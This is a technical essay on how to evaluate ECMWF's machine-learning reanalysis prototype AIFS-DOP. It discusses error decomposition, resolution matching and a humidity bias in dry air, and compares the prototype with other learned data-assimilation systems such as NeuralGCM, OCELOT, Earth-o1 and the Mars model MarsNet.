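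None of these would test the 1980s well, but recently digitised old measurements might. Course slides from ECMWF (2026) mention rescuing observations that no system has assimilated, and any from after 1981 that ERA5 lacks would be valuable here. They would no longer be an independent test of any later reanalysis that assimilated them. Campaign data have the same problem because Lean and colleagues plan to add them to AI-DOP's training, so ECMWF would have to set some campaigns aside for testing.

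The locations of the test observations matter as much as their number. If a dataset's wind RMSE is 2 m/s in well-observed regions and 4 m/s elsewhere, and each covers half the globe, the true global RMSE is √(½ · 2² + ½ · 4²), or 3.2 m/s. If 90% of the test observations come from the well-observed half, the measured RMSE is only 2.3 m/s. A campaign over the Southern Ocean could therefore provide more information about the method than thousands of extra stations in Europe.

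### What the measured error contains

The difference between a map and a measurement is not all the map's fault. If the causes are independent and none is biased, their squares add:

RMSE² = (error of the dataset)² + (error of the instrument)² + (mismatch between point and grid box)²

The last term exists because an anemometer measures the wind at one point, while a grid value represents the average over a box. Even a perfect box average would miss a gust front or the shelter of a hill. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching*, a 2026 paper on reconstructing the atmosphere with a generative network, used a grid of about 1.4 degrees, a little coarser than the prototype's. It found that ERA5 on this grid matched observed temperatures closely but winds less well, because such a grid cannot capture local winds.

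With a dataset error of 2 m/s, an instrument error of 1 m/s and a mismatch of 1.5 m/s, the RMSE is

√(2² + 1² + 1.5²) = √7.25 ≈ 2.7 m/s

Halving the dataset's error to 1 m/s lowers the RMSE only to 2.1 m/s, so the other two terms make the errors of different datasets look more similar than they are. If ERA5's error is 1.8 m/s and the prototype's is 2 m/s, the prototype's error is 11% larger, but its RMSE is only 6% larger. Many Aeolus winds are noisier, with random errors of around 5 m/s, and against those the two RMSEs would differ by only about 1%.

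"Close to ERA5" therefore means little unless the size of the instrument's error is known. Subtracting one dataset's squared RMSE from the other's avoids this problem, as long as the instrument error and the mismatch are the same for both datasets. These then cancel, leaving the difference between the datasets' own squared errors (0.76 m²/s² in the example, whichever instrument is used). The preprint's RMSEs would be enough for this calculation.

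### Matched resolution

The mismatch is the same only if the grid boxes are the same size. ERA5's 31 km boxes are closer to a point than the prototype's 112 km boxes, so ERA5 has an advantage unrelated to how well either method estimates the weather. Averaging ERA5's values over the larger boxes before comparing removes this advantage. The table shows the effect with invented but plausible wind errors, in metres per second.

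| | Error of the dataset | Instrument | Point and box | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 112 km | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.69 |
| ERA5 averaged to 112 km | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.55 |
| ERA5 at 31 km | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.29 |

The prototype's wind error is 0.40 m/s larger than that of ERA5 as published, but only 0.14 m/s larger when ERA5 is averaged to 112 km. The 0.14 m/s figure is the right one for judging whether a network can replace a weather model in a reanalysis, because the rest of the difference comes from the choice of grid and ECMWF already runs a 30 km version of the model. Someone choosing a dataset today to find the wind at a particular place would use ERA5 without averaging it, so the 0.40 m/s figure applies to them.

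The matched comparison may still slightly favor the prototype, because its fields are smoother than its grid requires and smoothness tends to lower RMSE. But ERA5's fields benefit from some hours of later observations, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

The result is impressive if it holds up outside the well-observed regions, where the network has to infer much of the wind from other measurements without a weather model.

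### ERA-Interim's level at the surface

A timeline in slides from ECMWF (2024) dates ERA-Interim to 2006–2019. It had a grid of about 80 km and was for years the standard reanalysis in climate research. Its accuracy is therefore good enough for much work on monthly averages and large weather systems.

Hersbach and colleagues found that forecasts started from ERA5 remain accurate for up to a day longer than those started from its predecessor, ERA-Interim. *Toward Actionable Predictability of Tropical Mesoscale Convective Systems through Large-scale Recurrent Environments* (2026), a study of large thunderstorm systems in South America, cites evaluations in which ERA5 had smaller biases than ERA-Interim and matched independent moisture measurements better. A user who took near-surface values from the prototype would lose some of this improvement. That might not matter for calculating a region's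 average temperature in a given month, but it could for estimating a wind farm's output.

ECMWF says the reconstruction's quality is between that of ERA-Interim and ERA5 for "some surface variables", which it doesn't name. How much worse it is than ERA5 for these variables is unclear, because "between" could mean nearly as good as ERA5 or barely better than ERA-Interim. For other surface variables, it may be worse than ERA-Interim or as good as ERA5.

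The surface result is even harder to interpret because ECMWF mentions matching resolutions only for upper-level wind. If the scientists compared surface values on the original grids, the prototype did better than ERA-Interim despite its coarser grid. If they averaged everything to 112 km, the result is less remarkable. The prototype's grid is about as coarse as that of ECMWF's 1985 forecasting model, according to the 2026 course slides.

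Temperatures are particularly hard to compare in mountains. Where the average height of a grid box is 500 m above a valley station, the box should be about 3 K colder than the station because air cools with height. Evaluators usually correct a reanalysis for this difference. But AIFS-DOP learns from stations, many of them in valleys, so its temperature for the box may already be closer to the valley's. The usual correction would then make it too warm.

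### Too much moisture in dry air

In the same part of its summary, ECMWF reports one clear fault in the prototype, which overestimates relative humidity (water vapour as a percentage of the amount at saturation) in some of the driest air, such as near the poles and in the stratosphere. ECMWF does not explain the fault in that part of the summary, so the causes below are inferences.

Poor measurements are the most likely cause. Radiosonde humidity sensors react slowly in the cold, so their readings can stay too moist for some distance after the balloon leaves a cloud. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* discards all radiosonde humidity data above 300 hPa, at about 9 km, because the sensors are unreliable there. Near the poles, the stratosphere begins at roughly that height. If ECMWF's scientists made a similar cut, the network had no examples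 of stratospheric humidity and had to extrapolate relationships from the moister air below. If they kept the data, it learned from values that were sometimes too moist.

A lack of satellite data is a less convincing explanation. Humidity sounders respond very weakly to the stratosphere, but humidity there changes so little that a network could do well by giving the same low value every day. The physics in ERA5's weather model favours low values because air mostly enters the stratosphere through a very cold layer above the tropics, where most of its vapour freezes out.

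The training loss could also contribute, because it gives little weight to errors in small values. If the true relative humidity in the stratosphere is 4% and the network predicts 8%, it predicts twice as much water vapour as there is, but the squared error is only 16. Predicting 65% instead of 50% lower down gives a squared error of 225, so training does far more to correct that. If the network predicted the logarithm of humidity, the squared errors would be 0.48 in the stratosphere and 0.07 lower down, so training would do more to correct the stratospheric error. However, measurement errors in very dry air would also count for more. Scaling each level by its own variability would be a milder remedy, and ECMWF's scientists may already do this.

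Minimising squared error also affects estimates of air that is only temporarily dry. A tongue of dry air from the stratosphere sometimes descends into the troposphere, where it might have a humidity of 5% beside air at 45%. If the observations suggest that either is equally likely at a given place, the best estimate is 25%, which is much too moist when the dry air is there. This cannot explain an error in the stratosphere itself, where the average is also dry.

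Different definitions of relative humidity probably don't explain why the network's output is too moist compared with ERA5. Radiosondes report humidity relative to saturation over liquid water, even far below freezing, while ERA5 uses saturation over ice in very cold air. At −40 °C, air that is saturated over ice has a relative humidity of only 68% over water. A network that had learned the radiosondes' convention would therefore look too dry compared with ERA5.

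The excess vapour matters little for a map of storms or surface temperature, but more for calculating how much heat the atmosphere traps, because even small amounts of vapour at these heights noticeably affect the result.

### Forecast scores as indirect evidence

Forecasts provide another independent test, because no system can have used observations from the future. A good forecast needs a reasonably good estimate of the weather at its start. However, forecast accuracy is only a rough measure of that estimate's quality, since forecast errors come partly from how the model predicts changes in the weather.

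The most detailed scores come from the June 2022 comparison, in which Boucher and colleagues checked GraphDOP and the IFS against station and radiosonde measurements. The table gives the results by variable for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics.

| Variable | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | 1.8 K for GraphDOP, 2.4 K for the IFS | Equal by day 4 |
| Wind at 10 m | GraphDOP better | GraphDOP better up to day 10 |
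| Temperature at 850 hPa | About equal for 24–36 hours | IFS better |
| Height at 500 hPa, wind at 200 hPa | About equal for 24–36 hours | IFS better by a wider margin |

By April 2026, Boucher and colleagues had GraphDOP forecasting conditions above the surface more accurately than the IFS at 12 hours, but less accurately at longer lead times. The equal errors over the first day fit well with the prototype's upper-level winds, which are forecasts of at most six hours.

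GraphDOP clearly beat the IFS at the surface, yet the prototype does not match ERA5 for some surface variables. One likely reason for this difference is that the IFS scores are for forecasts, whereas ERA5's 2 m temperature comes from an analysis that uses station reports. GraphDOP also benefited from training on station reports, an advantage that comparison with independent stations removes. Its surface forecasts were also on a grid of about 31 km, much finer than the prototype's.

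The faster growth of GraphDOP's upper-air errors could come from how it predicts the movement of weather systems or from small errors in its initial state. Only errors in the initial state would harm a reanalysis. Running the IFS once from the prototype's maps and once from ERA5's would distinguish the two causes, because the forecast model would be the same in both runs.

June is also a favourable month for GraphDOP, which makes larger errors in winter. Boucher and colleagues attribute the larger errors to weather that is harder to predict and to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow. Upper-air forecasts for the northern winter were still GraphDOP's main weakness in April 2026.

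The scores for AIFS-DOP itself, which Pinnington, Lean and colleagues published in June 2026, are more relevant because they cover a full year and use a grid of about 100 km. The model's strong results in the tropics, which Rivera singles out, are a little surprising, since wind is harder to infer from temperature there. But GraphDOP also forecast tropical temperature and height especially well for the first five days. This may be because weather models have lasting biases in the tropics, where day-to-day changes are small. For example, removing a constant bias of 0.4 K from a total error of 0.9 K lowers it by 10%, compared with only 2% in middle latitudes, where the total might be 2 K.

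The test year ran from 2021 to 2022, when all the modern sounders were in orbit. The scores therefore support the prototype's most recent maps much more than its maps of the 1980s.

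## Results from other groups that estimate the atmosphere with machine learning

Several other groups have used machine learning to estimate the state of the atmosphere from observations. Most of them also rely to some extent on a weather model or a reanalysis, so their results give some idea of what ECMWF's scientists gave up by leaving both out of AIFS-DOP.

### A weather model with learned parts

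NeuralGCM is a hybrid weather model that calculates the large-scale flow from the equations of motion and uses a network trained on reanalysis data for clouds, turbulence and other small-scale processes. Software can differentiate the whole model automatically to calculate how each starting value affects the weather days later, without a separate adjoint model. Hakim, Whitaker and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Window 4DVar for Reanalysis Using a Differentiable Weather Model*, used NeuralGCM in this way to reconstruct three months of weather with surface pressure as the only atmospheric measurement.

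They left out the first half of the 4D-Var cost function, which contains the matrix B and keeps the analysis close to the background forecast. Instead, they fitted the model to a longer stretch of observations, two to seven days, and added a small penalty on sudden changes in the first time step. Four days of surface pressure maps are consistent with far fewer states of the upper atmosphere than a single map is, because the winds and temperatures aloft affect where the lows move and how much they deepen.

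From January to March 2015, the method had 6,000 to 12,000 pressure reports every three hours. One day into a four-day window, its 500 hPa heights north of 20° N had an RMSE of 10.7 m against ERA5, which corresponds to an error of about half a kelvin in the mean temperature of the air below. 20CRv3, which assimilated the same reports on a finer grid, had an RMSE of 23.9 m. However, comparing against ERA5 favours the method, because NeuralGCM was trained on ERA5 and the experiment also took its sea-surface temperatures and sea ice from it.

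At the end of the window, where the method had no later observations, the RMSE was 14.7 m, so three days of later reports reduced the error by about 27%. AIFS-DOP does not benefit from later observations, although the gain would probably be smaller for a system with satellite data, which has less error to correct. Hakim and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that ECMWF's operational analysis is almost unaffected by observations more than three days old. AIFS-DOP's input covers 30 hours, less than half of that period, so a longer input might help where observations are sparse, but there would be little point in going beyond 72 hours.

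The physical core adds computing time. Each analysis took 50 iterations of four to five seconds each on one graphics processor. Reconstructing the prototype's 42 years at four analyses per day would take 140 to 180 days on that processor, with a much coarser grid than the prototype's, at about 310 km.

This approach is most interesting for the decades before 1981, when there were pressure readings but hardly any satellite data. The experiment does not settle how well it would work then, because the network was much denser in 2015 than in 1940. ECMWF could compare the two approaches directly by training a version of AIFS-DOP with surface pressure as its only input and reconstructing the same three months.

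### Networks that learn from ERA5

*FuXiWeather2* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces both halves of the assimilation cycle with neural networks. One makes a six-hour forecast, and the other corrects it on a 0.25° grid using satellite, station, ship and radiosonde data. The cycle can start from an empty map, and the developers gave it ten days to settle.

Training compares the corrected map with ERA5 everywhere and with measurements from stations, ships and radiosondes where they exist. For surface variables, the comparison with measurements has a weight of only 0.2, against 1 for ERA5, but each comparison is averaged over its own points. If 10,000 of the grid's roughly one million cells contain a surface report, each report has about 20 times the influence of the ERA5 value in the same cell (0.2/10,000 against 1/1,036,800). The network therefore learns to match the measurements where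 there are any and ERA5 elsewhere, though it may also apply what it learns at the stations to other places.

In a test from July 2023 to June 2024, Xu and colleagues found FuXiWeather2's analyses more accurate than ERA5 near the surface and in the lower troposphere. This supports the view of ECMWF's scientists that a network can be more accurate than ERA5 if it also learns from measurements. But FuXiWeather2 still relied on ERA5 for complete maps, so the result does not support leaving ERA5 out altogether.

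Some instruments were also missing from part of the training period, so the developers used physical formulas to calculate from ERA5 what those instruments would have measured. ECMWF could do the reverse and calculate what an MSU would have measured in recent years, which would give AIFS-DOP more training data for the instruments of the 1980s. Some of ERA5's errors would then enter through the inputs, but the training targets would still be real observations.

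*Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* tests generative methods trained only on ERA5. A network turns random noise into a realistic weather map in many small steps, and at each step the method nudges the map towards the station reports. The tests covered temperature, dew point and wind over the contiguous United States at 360 different hours in 2023. The researchers used 70% of the stations as input and kept 15% for the final test. The table shows how much Flow Guidance, one of the two best methods, and 3D-Var, a simpler version of 4D-Var without a time window, reduced the error compared with ERA5.

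| Network and method | At stations used as input | At unseen stations |
|---|---|---|
| 11,849 stations, 3D-Var | 49.7% | 33.3% |
| 11,849 stations, Flow Guidance | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| 1,000 stations, 3D-Var | 48.6% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 stations, Flow Guidance | 69.8% | 21.7% |

The generative method did better at unseen stations even though only 3D-Var received the ERA5 map for the same hour as its background. The generative method's lead was larger with fewer stations, which suggests that learned weather patterns are most useful for filling wide gaps. But the 3D-Var in this test spread every correction equally in all directions and treated each variable separately. It was much cruder than the 4D-Var used to produce ERA5, so the result does not show that a network could replace 4D-Var.

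When Flow Guidance was given fewer stations, it matched their observations more closely but was less accurate at stations it was not given. A close fit to the input is therefore poor evidence of accuracy between stations. In the sparse network, the generative methods' temperature and dew point were less accurate than ERA5's at places more than about 150 km from the nearest stations, although their winds were still better. The prototype's grid spacing is only slightly smaller than that distance. Unlike these methods, AIFS-DOP has satellite data to help it estimate the weather across wider gaps.

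### Analyses and observations as joint targets

Google's WeatherNext 3 makes forecasts, not reanalyses. It still starts from a physics-based analysis, but also uses hourly images from geostationary satellites. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026, *WeatherNext 3*) trained it to predict ERA5 and ECMWF's operational fields, along with station reports, satellite estimates of rainfall and the best tracks of tropical cyclones. They tested its 2024 forecasts at airport weather stations left out of the training. For short-range temperature forecasts, its error, measured by CRPS, was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

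One difficulty during its development is directly relevant to AIFS-DOP. When the part of the network that predicts station temperatures learned from real stations only, its maps had strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. The developers then added 2,000 random locations per hour, with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational system. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening the scores at the held-out stations.

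The held-out stations were a random sample of the existing ones, so they provided little information about regions with hardly any stations. ECMWF's independent observations may have the same limitation. If the prototype has similar biases, ECMWF cannot fix them in the same way without giving up training on observations alone.

### Observations as the only target

NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, has built a system much like GraphDOP. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) reports training it on observations from 2015 to 2023 and testing it on all of 2025. The system takes 12 hours of observations and predicts the next 12 in three-hour steps. The table compares its errors for temperature at 2 m with those of NOAA's physics-based model, GFS, and with the errors from repeating the last reading from the same station.

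| RMSE at surface stations | After 3 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | 3.23 K | 3.64 K |
| GFS | 2.75 K | 2.83 K |
| Last reading repeated | 2.51 K | 6.66 K |

After three hours, the station's last reading is still a more accurate forecast than either model's, probably because it already reflects the effects of the station's surroundings. By 12 hours, the daily temperature cycle has made that reading useless as a forecast. OCELOT has clearly learned something about how the weather changes, but it is less accurate than GFS. OCELOT's temperature errors against radiosondes, 3.2 to 5.2 K depending on height, would be too large for a reanalysis.

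OCELOT does not show that the method is limited to this accuracy. Its mesh has no information about elevation or coastlines, and it stores 192 numbers per mesh point, compared with GraphDOP's 1,024. Its developers also kept it more strictly independent of weather models by screening the observations with quality flags and plausibility checks, without ERA5. This might account for some of the larger errors, though the smaller network and missing terrain are more likely causes. Gholoubi and colleagues have not yet tested whether OCELOT's fields are in geostrophic balance, so OCELOT cannot yet be compared with ECMWF's results on physical consistency.

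In *Earth-o1*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and partner institutions, hid part of the observations in each 12-hour window and trained a network to reconstruct them from the rest. A separate network then makes the forecasts. Unlike AIFS-DOP's short forecasts, the reconstructions can use observations from later in the window. Users can request a value at any point instead of on a fixed grid.

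Gong and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 1.17 K for temperature at surface stations, at least as good as ERA5. This is weaker evidence of skill at filling gaps if the neural network had been given the station reports used to measure the error. The reconstruction remained nearly as accurate when they kept only 10% to 20% of the usual observations, and it degraded badly only below 5%. This is only limited encouragement for reconstructing the 1980s, because a thinned set of modern observations still includes some data from every type of instrument, while the observations from 1981 lack some types entirely.

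They also measured how the reconstruction loss fell with more training data (D samples) and a larger network (N weights):

L(D) = 6.53 · D^(−0.144)  L(N) = 3.34 · N^(−0.051)

Doubling the data lowers the loss by about 9.5%, while doubling the number of weights lowers it by 3.5%. If AIFS-DOP behaves similarly, ECMWF would gain more from using more of its archive than from a larger network. However, the formula describes adding more of the same kinds of data, and data from new instruments could help more or less.

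### MarsNet and the value of built-in structure

Mengwall and Battalio of Yale University developed MarsNet, which also reconstructs years of weather without learning from a reanalysis. Unlike AIFS-DOP, it works within a fixed assimilation procedure, and training adjusts only parts of that procedure.

Every two hours, MarsNet makes a short forecast, predicts the measurements for that window, and uses the actual measurements to correct the forecast. It starts from a climatology for each place, season and time of day, and adds a slowly changing bias correction, large-scale departures that last for days, changes in the daily temperature cycle, and finer detail down to about 120 km. Linear models carry the large-scale departures forward in time. Physical formulas describe processes such as heating by dust and transport by the wind, and small networks set the strength of these processes. MarsNet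 can also add a temperature change of up to 1 K per Martian day that none of these formulas explains.

The correction works like the weighting of a forecast against a thermometer. The forecast can move towards the average of nearby measurements by at most the fraction

k = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²/n)

Here σ_b is the expected error of the forecast, σ_o is the expected error of one measurement, and n is the effective number of nearby measurements, at most 16. With a forecast error of 1 K and a measurement error of 2 K, the fraction is 0.2 for one measurement, 0.5 for four and 0.8 for sixteen. Training can adjust the expected errors within limits and weaken the correction, but it cannot make the finer parts of the state overshoot the measurements.

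For the main test, the developers set aside radio-occultation temperatures that neither MarsNet nor the three existing reanalyses had used. The heights in the table are in scale heights above the ground. One scale height is the distance over which the pressure falls by a factor of 2.7, roughly 10 km on Mars.

| Height | RMSE of MarsNet | RMSE of the three reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4.2 K | 4.4–5.4 K |
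| 1–2 | 2.6 K | 2.6–3.2 K |
| 2–3 | 4.0 K | 3.9–4.6 K |
| 3–4 | 5.7 K | 5.2–5.7 K |
| 4–5 | 6.9 K | 5.5–5.9 K |

MarsNet is more accurate near the surface than EMARS, the best of the reanalyses there, only because EMARS has a larger constant bias. With the biases removed, EMARS's error is 3.5 K and MarsNet's is 4.0 K. EMARS is also more accurate near the surface on a smaller set of occultations from the Mars Express spacecraft, with an error of 5.7 K against MarsNet's 7.1 K. MarsNet's surface pressures are clearly the most accurate, with an error of about 10 Pa at the Curiosity rover against 20 to 46 Pa for the reanalyses, but it was trained on pressure readings from other days and the reanalyses assimilate none. At the two landing sites where the developers tested MarsNet's winds, they are less accurate than a simple climatology of those sites.

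Above three scale heights, a simple climatology fitted to satellite temperatures from other years was more accurate than MarsNet and all three reanalyses. ECMWF's summary of the preprint does not describe a comparison between the prototype and a simple climatology. Such a comparison would be especially useful for the southern hemisphere in the early 1980s.

Surprisingly, MarsNet estimated satellite temperatures about as well with its initial weights as it did after training. The trained model's skill was 0.24 to 0.29, on a scale where 0 is no better than climatology and 1 is perfect, and restoring the initial weights changed it by less than 0.01. Training reduced the surface pressure error against held-out occultations from 28 to 17 Pa, but it made the dust estimates worse.

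This result suggests that simple statistical fitting extracted most of the temperature information this design could use, leaving the neural network little to add. It does not show that learning is unimportant, because the developers had already fitted the "untrained" model's climatology, linear models and instrument corrections to observations. The experiment also does not show how an unrestricted network would have performed, though some of the restrictions were necessary. Without a limit on how fast large-scale temperature departures could grow, their variance in data gaps rose to as much as 300 times its normal value.

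Mars is an imperfect guide to the Earth in 1981, mainly because the Earth was much better observed. In MarsNet's earliest years, nearly all of the temperature data it assimilated came from one orbiting instrument, and there were no wind measurements to learn from. In 1981 the Earth had satellite sounders, thousands of surface stations and regular radiosonde launches. AIFS-DOP can also learn from later decades with far more data, while Mars has had no such period. These differences favour a less constrained network on Earth.

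Climatology is also a better fallback on Mars than on Earth, because Martian weather follows the season and time of day more closely. Over the Southern Ocean, knowing the typical weather is little help in locating the storms on a particular day. Built-in structure for the Earth would therefore have to include how storms move and grow, as NeuralGCM's equations do. *MarsNet* describes richer dynamics, such as a dynamical core, as the largest opportunity for improving its model.

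### Length of record and uncertainty

| System | Training target | Use of physics | Resolution | Years covered by the results | Uncertainty estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS-DOP prototype | Observations | None built in | 112 km | 1981–2022 | None described |
| 4D-Var with NeuralGCM | Reanalysis, for the learned part of the model | Equations of motion | About 310 km | January–March 2015 | None |
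| FuXiWeather2 | ERA5 and direct measurements | None in the networks | 0.25° (28 km) | July 2023–June 2024 | None |
| Flow Guidance | ERA5 | None built in | 0.25°, United States only | 360 hours in 2023 | 16 samples |
| WeatherNext 3 | Analyses and observations | Starts from a physics-based analysis | 0.1° near the surface, 0.25° aloft | Forecasts for 2024 and mid-2026 | 64 members |
| OCELOT | Observations | None built in | Mesh of about 110 km | 2025 | None |
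| Earth-o1 | Observations | None built in | Any point | Selected periods, 2017–2023 | None |
| MarsNet | Observations | Fixed formulas with learned strengths | About 120 km | Nine Mars years (17 Earth years) | Four members |

Of these systems, only AIFS-DOP has produced a dataset covering several decades. The hardest part of a long reanalysis is keeping it consistent while the instruments change, and most of the other systems have not had to do this. MarsNet is an exception, and it had no temperature profiles for about a Mars year between its two main instruments.

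The systems cannot be ranked by their published errors. Earth-o1's mean absolute error of 1.17 K would correspond to an RMSE of about 1.5 K if the errors were normally distributed, less than half of OCELOT's 3.2 K. But Earth-o1 reconstructed the window it had observations for, while OCELOT forecast three hours ahead, at different stations and in a different year. Gholoubi and colleagues decided against a numerical comparison with GraphDOP for similar reasons, saying it would require the same archive, observation types, forecast windows, target variables and verification method.

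An uncertainty estimate would be especially valuable in a long record, because the quality of the maps changes with the observations. MarsNet's estimated temperature uncertainty roughly doubled within 30 to 40 Martian days after regular profiles from its first instrument stopped, and halved within a day when the second instrument began providing data. Users of the AIFS-DOP prototype get no such warning about its maps of the 1980s. Producing several ensemble members is not enough to make an uncertainty estimate reliable, though. MarsNet's estimate was far too small in some of the early years and too large in another.
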